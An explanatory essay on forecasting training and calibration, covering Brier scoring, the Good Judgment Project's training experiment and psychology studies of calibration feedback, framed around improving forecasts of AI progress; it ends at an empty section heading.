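# Forecasting training and prediction markets as ways to improve judgement about AI progress

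## What are calibration and accuracy, and how are they scored?

Forecasting training teaches people to state predictions as probabilities and learn from the results. A typical course teaches them to start from how often similar things have happened, revise as news comes in and average several estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. Weather services, psychologists and intelligence agencies have worked with probability forecasts for decades. AI researchers and policy staff now make such forecasts too, about when AI systems will reach some ability or what harm they might do. Judging whether training or trading would improve those forecasts first requires a definition of improvement, which is harder to give than it seems.

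Suppose a researcher says there is a 70% chance that AI systems will do most AI research without human supervision by 2030. If that happens, the researcher looks good, but so does a colleague who said 95%. If it doesn't, the researcher can fairly reply that 70% left a 30% chance of this. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so judging anything in between requires looking at many forecasts together.

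In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities on a long list of questions, and the organisers score them as each question "resolves", meaning that its answer becomes known. The best-known example ran from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Its hundreds of questions ranged from elections and regime change to the Eurozone crisis and the spread of disease (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, called the top 2% of its forecasters each year "superforecasters".

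### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A person who calls a set of events 80% likely is well calibrated if 80% of them happen, overconfident if only 60% do, and underconfident if 95% do.

Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Many papers call it "resolution", which can be confusing because forecasters also say that questions "resolve".

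A person can be well calibrated but have little accuracy if they rely on a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a reference class of similar past cases. The Good Judgment Project's training told forecasters to start with the base rate. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) calls this taking the outside view. This is good advice, but it leaves open which cases are similar. For a question about whether AI will solve a given benchmark within a year, the reference class might be every AI benchmark ever published or only those from the past two years, and the two classes could have very different base rates.

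### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squaring it and averaging over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For yes/no questions the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

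Here N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and y the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a perfectly wrong one scores 1.

Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared error on "rain" to the squared error on "no rain". The IARPA tournament used this scale. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on what then happens and scores 0.125. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same forecast scores 0.0625. For yes/no questions, a score on Brier's scale is always twice the score on the other. Papers do not always make clear which scale they use, and a reader who mixes them up will wrongly think one group of forecasters is twice as bad as another.

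Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on the 0 to 2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, on the 0 to 1 scale. Stating either 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. In general, for a belief b and a stated probability p, the expected score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b.

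Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and Brier wrote that under it a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". *The Brier score and its decomposition* (Kolassa) points out that the score would lose this property if it used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

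The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses the logarithm of the probability placed on what happened. It penalises confident mistakes far more heavily, with an infinite penalty for someone who called the event impossible. Course designers sometimes want a rule that learners find more intuitive. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes building a training app whose users expected to gain points for being right and lose points for being wrong. One standard proper rule confused them because it can award points for placing as little as 29% on the correct answer. Greenberg was willing to give up some properness where it interfered with learning.

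Even under a proper scoring rule, prizes can give forecasters a reason to submit probabilities they don't believe. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes a World Cup tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. Leading with a few matches to go, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect the lead. Players just behind a leader have the opposite motive, because they can overtake only by submitting bolder probabilities than they believe. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) suspect that something similar happened to the superforecasters. About ten days before questions closed, these elite teams became more biased than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were setting forecasts to zero with a week still left for surprises.

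Luck is a bigger problem. Because the penalty is the square of the error, being off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average penalty, while the chance outcome of a single question moves the score by much more. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions that are really coin flips, a forecaster who is always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true odds. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. Someone who makes a dozen forecasts about AI each year would need more than eight years to reach 100 questions.

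### Splitting the score

A Brier score mixes together how well calibrated the forecaster is, how well the forecaster discriminates and how hard the questions were. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull these apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Both calibration error and discrimination use forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged the same way. It is subtracted because more discrimination is better. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the questions and peaks at 0.25, when half of the events happen.

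Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten statements a 90% probability, and six turn out to be true. The six true statements score 0.01 each and the four false ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the forecaster had given all ten 60%, the average would have improved to 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the calibration error, (0.9 − 0.6)². Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error always equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the frequency that actually went with it.

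The 60% forecaster is now perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten statements to believe. The remaining 0.24 is all uncertainty, and discrimination is zero. A third forecaster might sort the statements into two groups, giving 80% to five, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores better because the sorting separates the statements more likely to be true from those less likely to be.

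| Forecasts on the same ten statements | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Calibration error is also easier to correct from outside than poor discrimination. An employer who learns that the events an analyst calls 90% likely happen only 60% of the time can adjust the forecasts without the analyst's help. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always restore calibration, at least in principle, but cannot add discrimination. So a course that improves only calibration does help, but an employer with enough past forecasts could make the same improvement in a spreadsheet.

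In practice, calibration error is often a small part of the total score. In Kolassa's example of 64 invented forecasts, the one glaring fault is that two of the eight events rated impossible happened, yet calibration error makes up just 0.012 of the score of 0.199. Most of the rest reflects how hard the questions were, so raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always gives a town's average chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains on 10% of days and 0.25 if it rains on 50%.

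The split has a weakness when applied to mixed lists of questions, including most lists about AI. It relies on a base rate, which requires "yes" to mean the same thing throughout. Merkle and Hartman point out that this is easy for rain, but that in a list covering wars, share prices and epidemics, the first-listed answer is an arbitrary label. If "Will the company release the model by June?" is reworded as "Will June pass without a release?", the forecaster's Brier score stays the same, but the base rate and the three parts of the split change. To avoid this problem, Satopää and colleagues recoded the tournament's yes/no questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which occurred on roughly one question in five.

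### Yes/no questions and range questions

Many forecasts about AI give a range for a number or a date, rather than the probability of an event. The forecaster fixes a confidence level and chooses the range. For example, someone might be 90% sure that a training run will cost between x and y, or that some advance will come between two dates. A calibrated person's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, and overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. In experiments, people's 90% ranges have typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time.

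Counting hits is not enough to score ranges, because a forecaster can get a 90% hit rate by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, much as a forecaster can be well calibrated by always predicting the base rate. A sensible score also has to reward narrow ranges, as Greenberg's rules do when the truth lies near the middle of the range.

The same people can be overconfident in one format and underconfident in the other. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial calibration training course, using only questions about city populations. In calibration training, people practise stating their confidence on questions with known answers and get feedback on how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident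 when they gave ranges and underconfident when they judged statements true or false. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated but their true/false judgements were not, so a test with only range questions would have made the course look clearly successful. Analysts who improved most on one format did not tend to improve on the other.

### Confidence, knowledge and consistency

A programme can lower someone's Brier score in three ways. It can adjust their confidence, as when the forecaster above learns to say 60% instead of 90%. It can add knowledge that helps them tell one case from another. It can also make them more consistent, since a person who gives 70% on Monday and 50% on Thursday from the same evidence is adding error unrelated to the events being forecast.

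Satopää and colleagues use a game to separate knowledge from inconsistency. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Forecasters who know neither result should say 25%, which scores 0.1875 on average on the 0 to 1 scale. A forecaster who learns the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and the average score falls to 0.125. If the forecaster instead hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, half the forecasts are still 50% and half are 0%, but they no longer track the outcome. The average score rises to 0.25, which is worse than knowing neither result and the same as saying 50% every time.

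Their statistical model estimates information, noise and bias from many people's forecasts of many events. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the rest. Bias, in their sense, is a steady tendency to put the probability of change too high or too low. The model has no separate term for overconfidence, which counts mostly as noise because random error added to well-calibrated forecasts pushes them too far towards 0% and 100%. Forecasters whose judgements only become less noisy will therefore also look less overconfident, and a calibration score alone is not enough to distinguish them from forecasters who have learned to move every forecast towards 50%.

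## Does an hour of training make forecasters more accurate?

The most thorough test of forecasting training took place inside the IARPA tournament. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to take an online course lasting less than an hour and gave the others no training. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 12% better than the others'. The project's staff did not choose the questions used to test the forecasters.

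### How the experiment worked

The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid them $150 to $250 a year for taking part and rewarded accuracy only with a place on a leaderboard.

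In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. The groups combined three training conditions (none, "scenario" training or probability training) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in a team). Each course took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could go back to it during the year.

Every year the forecasters saw 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose which ones to answer and could change their forecasts until a question closed. The researchers calculated a Brier score, on the 0 to 2 scale, for each day a question was open, using the forecaster's latest forecast, and then averaged the daily scores. They also compared each score with the average for the same question, so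 that nobody could look skilled by choosing easy questions.

### What the course taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) describes how the course changed. The scenario training in year 1 resembled what intelligence agencies already taught, which was to question assumptions and think through the best and worst cases. The probability training covered base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The researchers merged the two in year 2. In year 3 they expanded the combined course into a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, with six letters about probability and four about politics. They kept it almost unchanged in year 4.

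A question from year 1 of the tournament shows how the checklist works, although the forecasters who answered it had seen only the earlier version of the course. The question, posed on 1 September 2011, was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December.

| Letter | Advice | Applied to the China Sea question |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Find out how often such clashes have happened in past four-month periods: about 20% of the time |
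| H | Hunt for the right information | Look for counts of past incidents and news of current fishing disputes |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | Lower the figure as quiet weeks pass, and raise it if ships start to collide |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Work out how fast the probability should fall as time runs out |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | Afterwards, ask whether the reasoning was poor or an unlikely thing happened |
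| S | Select the right questions to answer (in year 4, the right level of effort for each) | Decide whether another hour would be better spent on a different question |
| K | Know the power players and their preferences | Ask whether the governments involved want a confrontation |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | Check how coastguards normally deal with illegal fishing boats |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | Consider how the dispute looks from each capital |
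| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans | Leave room for a death that no government planned |

The first number comes from C. If a clash occurs in 20% of four-month periods and is equally likely at any time, the chance of one falls to 11% with two months left and to about 4% with 20 days left. The project's best forecasters similarly started at around 20% and gradually lowered their forecasts.

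A sound method can still do badly on a single question. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. A forecaster who had followed the formula exactly would have scored about 1.55, compared with 0.03 if the year had ended without such a killing. Teams with training averaged 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

Choosing the comparison class takes more judgement than the arithmetic. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, which US intelligence judged very likely to have weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 4% of countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to 17%. The highest of these starting points is about four times the lowest, but an analyst who began at any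 of them would have needed strong evidence to reach the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence.

### How much accuracy improved

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone.

| Year | Untrained: people and score | Trained: people and score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152 people, 0.42 | 119 people, 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 152 people, 0.42 | 113 people, 0.38 | 11% |
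| 2 | 194 people, 0.39 | 205 people, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 people, 0.34 | 97 people, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 people, 0.38 | 102 people, 0.35 | 7% |

*Average Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale; lower is better.*

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, which leaves out the result for year 2. The paper's text also appears to swap the two groups in year 4, which would mean that training made forecasters less accurate, but the tables consistently show the trained group ahead.

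These gains are modest, though larger than they look as percentages. Someone who answers 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.50. In year 2, the untrained forecasters beat that by 0.11 and the trained ones by 0.16. The average trained forecaster did better than roughly 70% of untrained forecasters in year 2 and about 60% in years 3 and 4. After year 1, Chang and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on how well people did on reasoning tests.

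The political half of the checklist was added in year 3, when the accuracy gain from training fell by half. The questions and many of the forecasters had also changed, so the smaller gain does not show that the new material did harm, but it also gives no reason to think the material helped.

### Which advice went with accuracy

In year 4 the project asked trained forecasters to tick the letters they had used whenever they explained a forecast. They wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one letter for 69% of them. They ticked H, hunting for information, most often, at 2,992 times. Only 580 explanations cited comparison classes, but the forecasts that went with them were the most accurate. When the analysis accounted for all ten items, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better scores.

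The post-mortem and "other perspectives" items were associated with worse scores. For the post-mortem, this is probably because people conduct one after they have got something wrong, but "other perspectives" has no similarly obvious explanation. Excluding those two items, the probability items as a group were associated with better accuracy, and the political items made no detectable difference.

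This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because nobody assigned the letters at random. Forecasters may have used comparison classes when they already understood the question well. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although many came from the same person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the rest of the checklist is useless, because they designed the course to win a tournament and never tested the parts separately.

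### Could something else explain the gain?

The comparison left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer in a year. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but removing people afterwards can undo this. If the course discouraged less committed forecasters, those who remained in the trained group would be unusually keen, and might have done better even if the course had taught them nothing.

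In year 1, the comparison seems to have lost more trained people than untrained ones. Each group started with 177 people on average, but the comparison kept 152 people from the untrained group and only 119 and 113 from the two trained groups. Mellers and colleagues also found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions. In year 2, each group started with a little over 200 people and nearly all of them stayed in the comparison, yet the gain from training was the largest of the four years. Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit in both of the first two years when they analysed almost everyone, including people in teams.

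However, three quarters of the people in the year 2 comparison were returning from year 1 and had already chosen to carry on, so new recruits provide a cleaner test. Training improved their scores by 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4. None of these results is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If training did nothing, gaps this large would arise by chance 7%, 30% and 6% of the time. But the groups were small (46 untrained and 52 trained recruits in year 2, for example), and three gains in a row would be harder to attribute to chance than any one of them.

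Another weakness is that the untrained group got no course, rather than a course on some other subject, so part of the benefit could have come from feeling like a trained forecaster. The year 1 results give this idea some support, since two quite different courses produced almost the same gain among people working alone. But in the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues used, probability training worked better than scenario training, so the content seems to have mattered. The benefit also didn't come simply from putting in more hours, since in year 4 trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting, against 4.1 for untrained people.

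#### Updating

The most serious doubt comes from the daily scoring. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the answer turns out to be no. Two people start at 40%. One never updates the forecast and scores 0.32, while the other drops to 10% halfway through and scores 0.17 (lower is better). The second person's score is almost twice as good, even though their initial judgement was no better.

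Trained forecasters did update more. Chang and colleagues give these averages for the number of forecasts each person made per question:

| Year | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 3.11 |

The average of 4.27 forecasts per question is suspect because the paper also reports that trained forecasters made 113 forecasts each that year. People who answered more than 30 questions at that rate would have made at least 128. The two numbers must come from different counts or different groups of people.

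Chang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came from updating. They estimated how much training raised the number of forecasts per question and how strongly extra forecasts were associated with better scores, then multiplied the two. In year 1, updating accounted for 0.02 of a total gap of about 0.12 on the scale that adjusts for question difficulty. In year 3, it accounted for 0.02 of 0.09. The effect through updating was not statistically significant in years 2 and 4, although they describe the analysis as successful in three of the four years in the paper's discussion. On these numbers, updating explains perhaps a fifth of the gain in years 1 and 3 and very little in years 2 and 4.

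A mediation analysis can be misleading because forecasters chose how often to update. Those who updated more frequently may also have been more careful in other ways, and a count of updates does not measure whether the updates were well timed.

Scores from the first week of a question, when forecasters have had little time to update, are more direct evidence. Mellers and colleagues calculated them for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Among people working alone, probability training improved the first-week score from 0.44 to 0.40 in year 1 and from 0.46 to 0.42 in year 2, about as much as it improved scores overall. In teams, the first-week score improved clearly with training in year 1, from 0.42 to 0.35, but worsened slightly in year 2, from 0.38 to 0.40. Across all forecasters in year 2, the first-week benefit was not statistically significant. After adjusting for how early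 people made their first forecast and how often they updated, the researchers still found that training was associated with better scores in both years.

The later course also taught updating, so the gain from updating is real for someone who will follow a question for months. It matters less to an official who has to put one number about AI into a memo and will never revise it. The first-week results are the better guide for that official.

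### Less overconfidence

The course warned people about overconfidence and included a short quiz with feedback on their confidence. Moore and colleagues examined whether this worked, using 494,552 forecasts from the first three years by the 2,860 people who made at least one. They measured confidence as the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely, and compared it with how often that outcome occurred.

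On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%.) Earlier research, most of it not about forecasting, had found average overconfidence of about 9 points.

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
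| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

*The last column can differ by 0.1 from the gap between the other two because of rounding.*

Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit did not fade over the forecasting year. About two thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. Overconfidence fell by a similar number of points among people working in teams, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

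Forecasters in every group, including those who took the course, were overconfident when they gave very high probabilities. Across the tournament, 7.8% of forecasts gave an outcome a probability of 100%, and those outcomes occurred only 84% of the time. Outcomes given a probability of 95% occurred more often, 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were least accurate when made early in the period a question was open, with only about 70% of them proving right.

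The untrained forecasters were already much better calibrated than the people in earlier studies. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scoring and clear feedback helped, but every group got both, so the experiment cannot show how much difference they made. It also cannot show whether the course would work for people who never see their scores, like most people who make predictions at work.

Lower overconfidence accounts for very little of the gain in accuracy. Overconfidence of 4.3 percentage points on every forecast would add less than 0.004 to a Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale, while training improved scores by 0.02 to 0.05. Some of the remaining gain could come from reducing miscalibration that cancels out in the average, where people are too high on some forecasts and too low on others. But Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved discrimination, the ability to give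 higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, and the evidence for this was stronger than for better calibration.

### Less noise

Satopää and colleagues used their model of bias, information and noise (BIN) to explain the trained forecasters' better discrimination, and their conclusion differed from the usual one, that the forecasters knew more.

In the model, everything that bears on an event, including future news, adds up to a single sum of evidence, and the event happens if that sum is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of the sum and turns it into a probability. Information measures how closely the readings follow the true sum, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Noise has no upper limit, and a level of 1 means that a forecaster is reacting to as much irrelevant material as there is relevant material in total. The model assumes that forecasters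 don't know about their own noise, since they would otherwise correct for it.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to 191 yes/no questions from the tournament, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved. Untrained people working alone had an information level of 0.34 and a noise level of 0.91. Trained people had the same information level but a lower noise level of 0.70. Both groups overestimated the chance of change by almost the same amount.

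The researchers then calculated how much each component contributed to the better scores. Each contribution depends on the order in which the components change, because better information helps little when forecasts are mostly noise. They therefore averaged over every possible order. They did the same for teamwork and for the superforecasters.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
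|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training, people in teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

*Improvement as a share of the comparison group's Brier score.*

Noise reduction contributed most to the improvement in every row, but it accounted for almost all of the improvement only for training. Teams, whose members could share news and challenge one another, improved on all three counts. So did the superforecasters, but the project had picked them for their earlier scores, so a very noisy forecaster would have had little chance of qualifying.

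The result for training is surprising because the course was designed to correct biases such as ignoring base rates. Satopää and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. Starting from a base rate may have given people a steadier first estimate. They may also have become more consistent at turning a hunch like "very likely" into a probability, having learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means only 9 to 1.

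The finding also suggests that trained forecasters did not gain mainly by updating on the news. If they had, their forecasts should have contained more information than those of untrained people, but the model's estimates showed no difference 30 days before the answer was known.

How much to trust this finding depends on the model. It could count a systematic error it doesn't represent as noise, and it largely treats overconfidence as noise by design. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, and it recovered the right values reasonably well even when they violated some of its assumptions. But the analysis reuses forecasts from the same tournament, so it offers an explanation of the training effect without independently confirming it.

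If training works by reducing random error, the course may be less useful to organisations that already average several people's forecasts, because averaging removes some of that error too. An analyst who works alone probably has more to gain.

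## Does calibration practice improve self-knowledge, or only lower confidence?

The Good Judgment Project's course included a short quiz with feedback on confidence, but it also taught base rates and much else, so the effect of calibration practice can't be isolated from its results. Psychologists have tested such practice separately since the 1950s. In many of their experiments people became less confident, which is an improvement for anyone who started out too confident. There is much less evidence that people got better at telling which of their answers were likely to be right.

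### How a calibration exercise works

Kelly and Mandel tested an online course on Canadian intelligence analysts. The course, sold by the consulting firm Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours. Trainees watch six videos and take six quizzes, which contain 100 true/false statements and 100 range questions in all. For example, a trainee might read that King John sealed Magna Carta before Muhammad was born, judge this false and state 80% confidence in that answer.

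Trainees then get two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is the correct answer to each question. Performance feedback compares confidence with results over many questions, and might show that only 13 of the 20 answers a trainee marked 80% were right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an account of such training from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggests that this trainee should report 65% whenever they feel as sure as they did about those answers.

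The course also teaches the equivalent bet test, which helps trainees put a number on how sure they feel. The trainee imagines choosing between two games. One pays $1,000 if the trainee's answer is right. The other is a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to the trainee's stated confidence, here 80%. A trainee who would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who would rather bet on the answer should raise it. The trainee repeats this until the two games seem equally attractive.

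To check a 90% range, the trainee compares a bet on each end with a bet on a wheel that wins 95% of the time, because the range leaves a 5% chance that the true value falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above. If the trainee would rather bet on the wheel than on the true value being above the lower end, the lower end has to move down.

The equivalent bet test can help people state a probability that matches how confident they feel, but it can't correct misplaced confidence. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer will still bet on it rather than on a wheel with known odds.

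The remaining technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein proposed for planning projects. Trainees assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and then revise it. Someone who has given a range for the population of Toronto might realise that they know little about Toronto and widen the range.

### People learn most of it in one step

In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), volunteers answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the volunteers seemed to need no training because they already used probabilities well on some tasks.

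*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) found a similar jump when people made real forecasts about football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration helped, but all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and feedback on discrimination worked no better than outcome feedback.

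A sudden improvement looks more like the discovery of a simple rule, such as "take ten points off", than like people learning to judge their own uncertainty more precisely, which would probably happen gradually with practice. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) interpreted the 11-session experiment this way in *Reasons for Confidence*. They suggested that the volunteers had learned "to make simple adjustments in the magnitude" of the probabilities they reported.

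If calibration practice only teaches people to lower their confidence, it helps only those who were overconfident. For example, two people might each say they are 80% sure of every answer, when one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. If both say 70% after a course and their accuracy hasn't changed, the first is now well calibrated, but the second is underconfident by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

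| | Brier score when saying 80% | Brier score when saying 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident person, right 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Underconfident person, right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.13 |

*Expected scores on the 0 to 1 scale; lower is better.*

The cut improves the overconfident person's score by 0.01 and worsens the underconfident person's by 0.03. The harm is larger than the gain because the score squares the error, and the underconfident person's error has grown from ten points to twenty.

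The two people could also be one person answering equal numbers of hard and easy questions. If this person says 80% throughout and gets 70% of the hard questions and 90% of the easy ones right, they are perfectly calibrated on average and score 0.16. Lowering their confidence to 70% on every question worsens the score to 0.17. Learning to say 70% on the hard questions and 90% on the easy ones would improve it to 0.15, and only this last change requires self-knowledge.

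### Hard questions and easy ones

Most people are in roughly this position. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. In a report for the US Navy, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) measured this with a ratio:

Sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions) / (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

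Self-knowledge can be scored by dividing the change in confidence between easy and hard questions by the change in accuracy. A score of 1 means that confidence rises and falls exactly as much as accuracy, and 0 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Lowering confidence by ten percentage points on every answer doesn't change the score, so the score is a good way to distinguish self-knowledge from caution.

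The researchers gave 500 questions to three groups: people with no training, people who had taken their calibration training three to twelve months earlier, and eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Most of the questions asked which of two places had more people. The researchers classed a question as easy if the two numbers being compared were far apart, so the classification did not depend on how well participants did.

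| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 5.7 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| 15 trained people | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| 8 experts | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

*Negative overconfidence means underconfidence.*

The trained people had the lowest calibration error, so some effect of the training seems to have lasted for months. But they were no more sensitive to difficulty than people who had never trained, and ten of the 15 were now underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this group had been lucky with the test, which happened to be about as hard as their training quizzes.

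All eight experts were underconfident, apparently because they had overcorrected after reading that people are overconfident. They were also the most sensitive group, which is the best sign in these early studies that people can learn more than caution. However, nobody had measured their sensitivity before they took up the subject, and they also knew more of the answers. The project's final report, Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, describes the same experts' lower confidence as a "technical correction" and states that they were no more sensitive than untrained people, which is hard to reconcile with the ratios in the table.

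In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) ran a cleaner test by assigning people to training at random. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half easy, judging by other students' answers. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, another heard a half-hour art history lecture, and a third did an unrelated task.

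| Group | Overconfidence on hard slides, before and after (points) | Overconfidence on easy slides, before and after (points) | Discrimination on hard slides, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Unrelated task | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Calibration feedback greatly reduced overconfidence on the hard slides and made students slightly underconfident on the easy ones. The feedback didn't improve their ability to tell the periods apart. The lecture improved that ability, but it also made students more overconfident on the easy slides, because their confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

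The feedback did little harm on the easy slides, since being 2.2 points underconfident is no worse than being 4.2 points overconfident. But the students started out overconfident on both sets, so a general drop in confidence was bound to make their calibration look fairly good. The sensitivity ratio, calculated from the published averages, rose from 0.11 to 0.22 in the feedback group and from 0.17 to 0.24 among students who did the unrelated task. Most of the feedback group's small gain could therefore have come from seeing more slides.

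### The Canadian analysts

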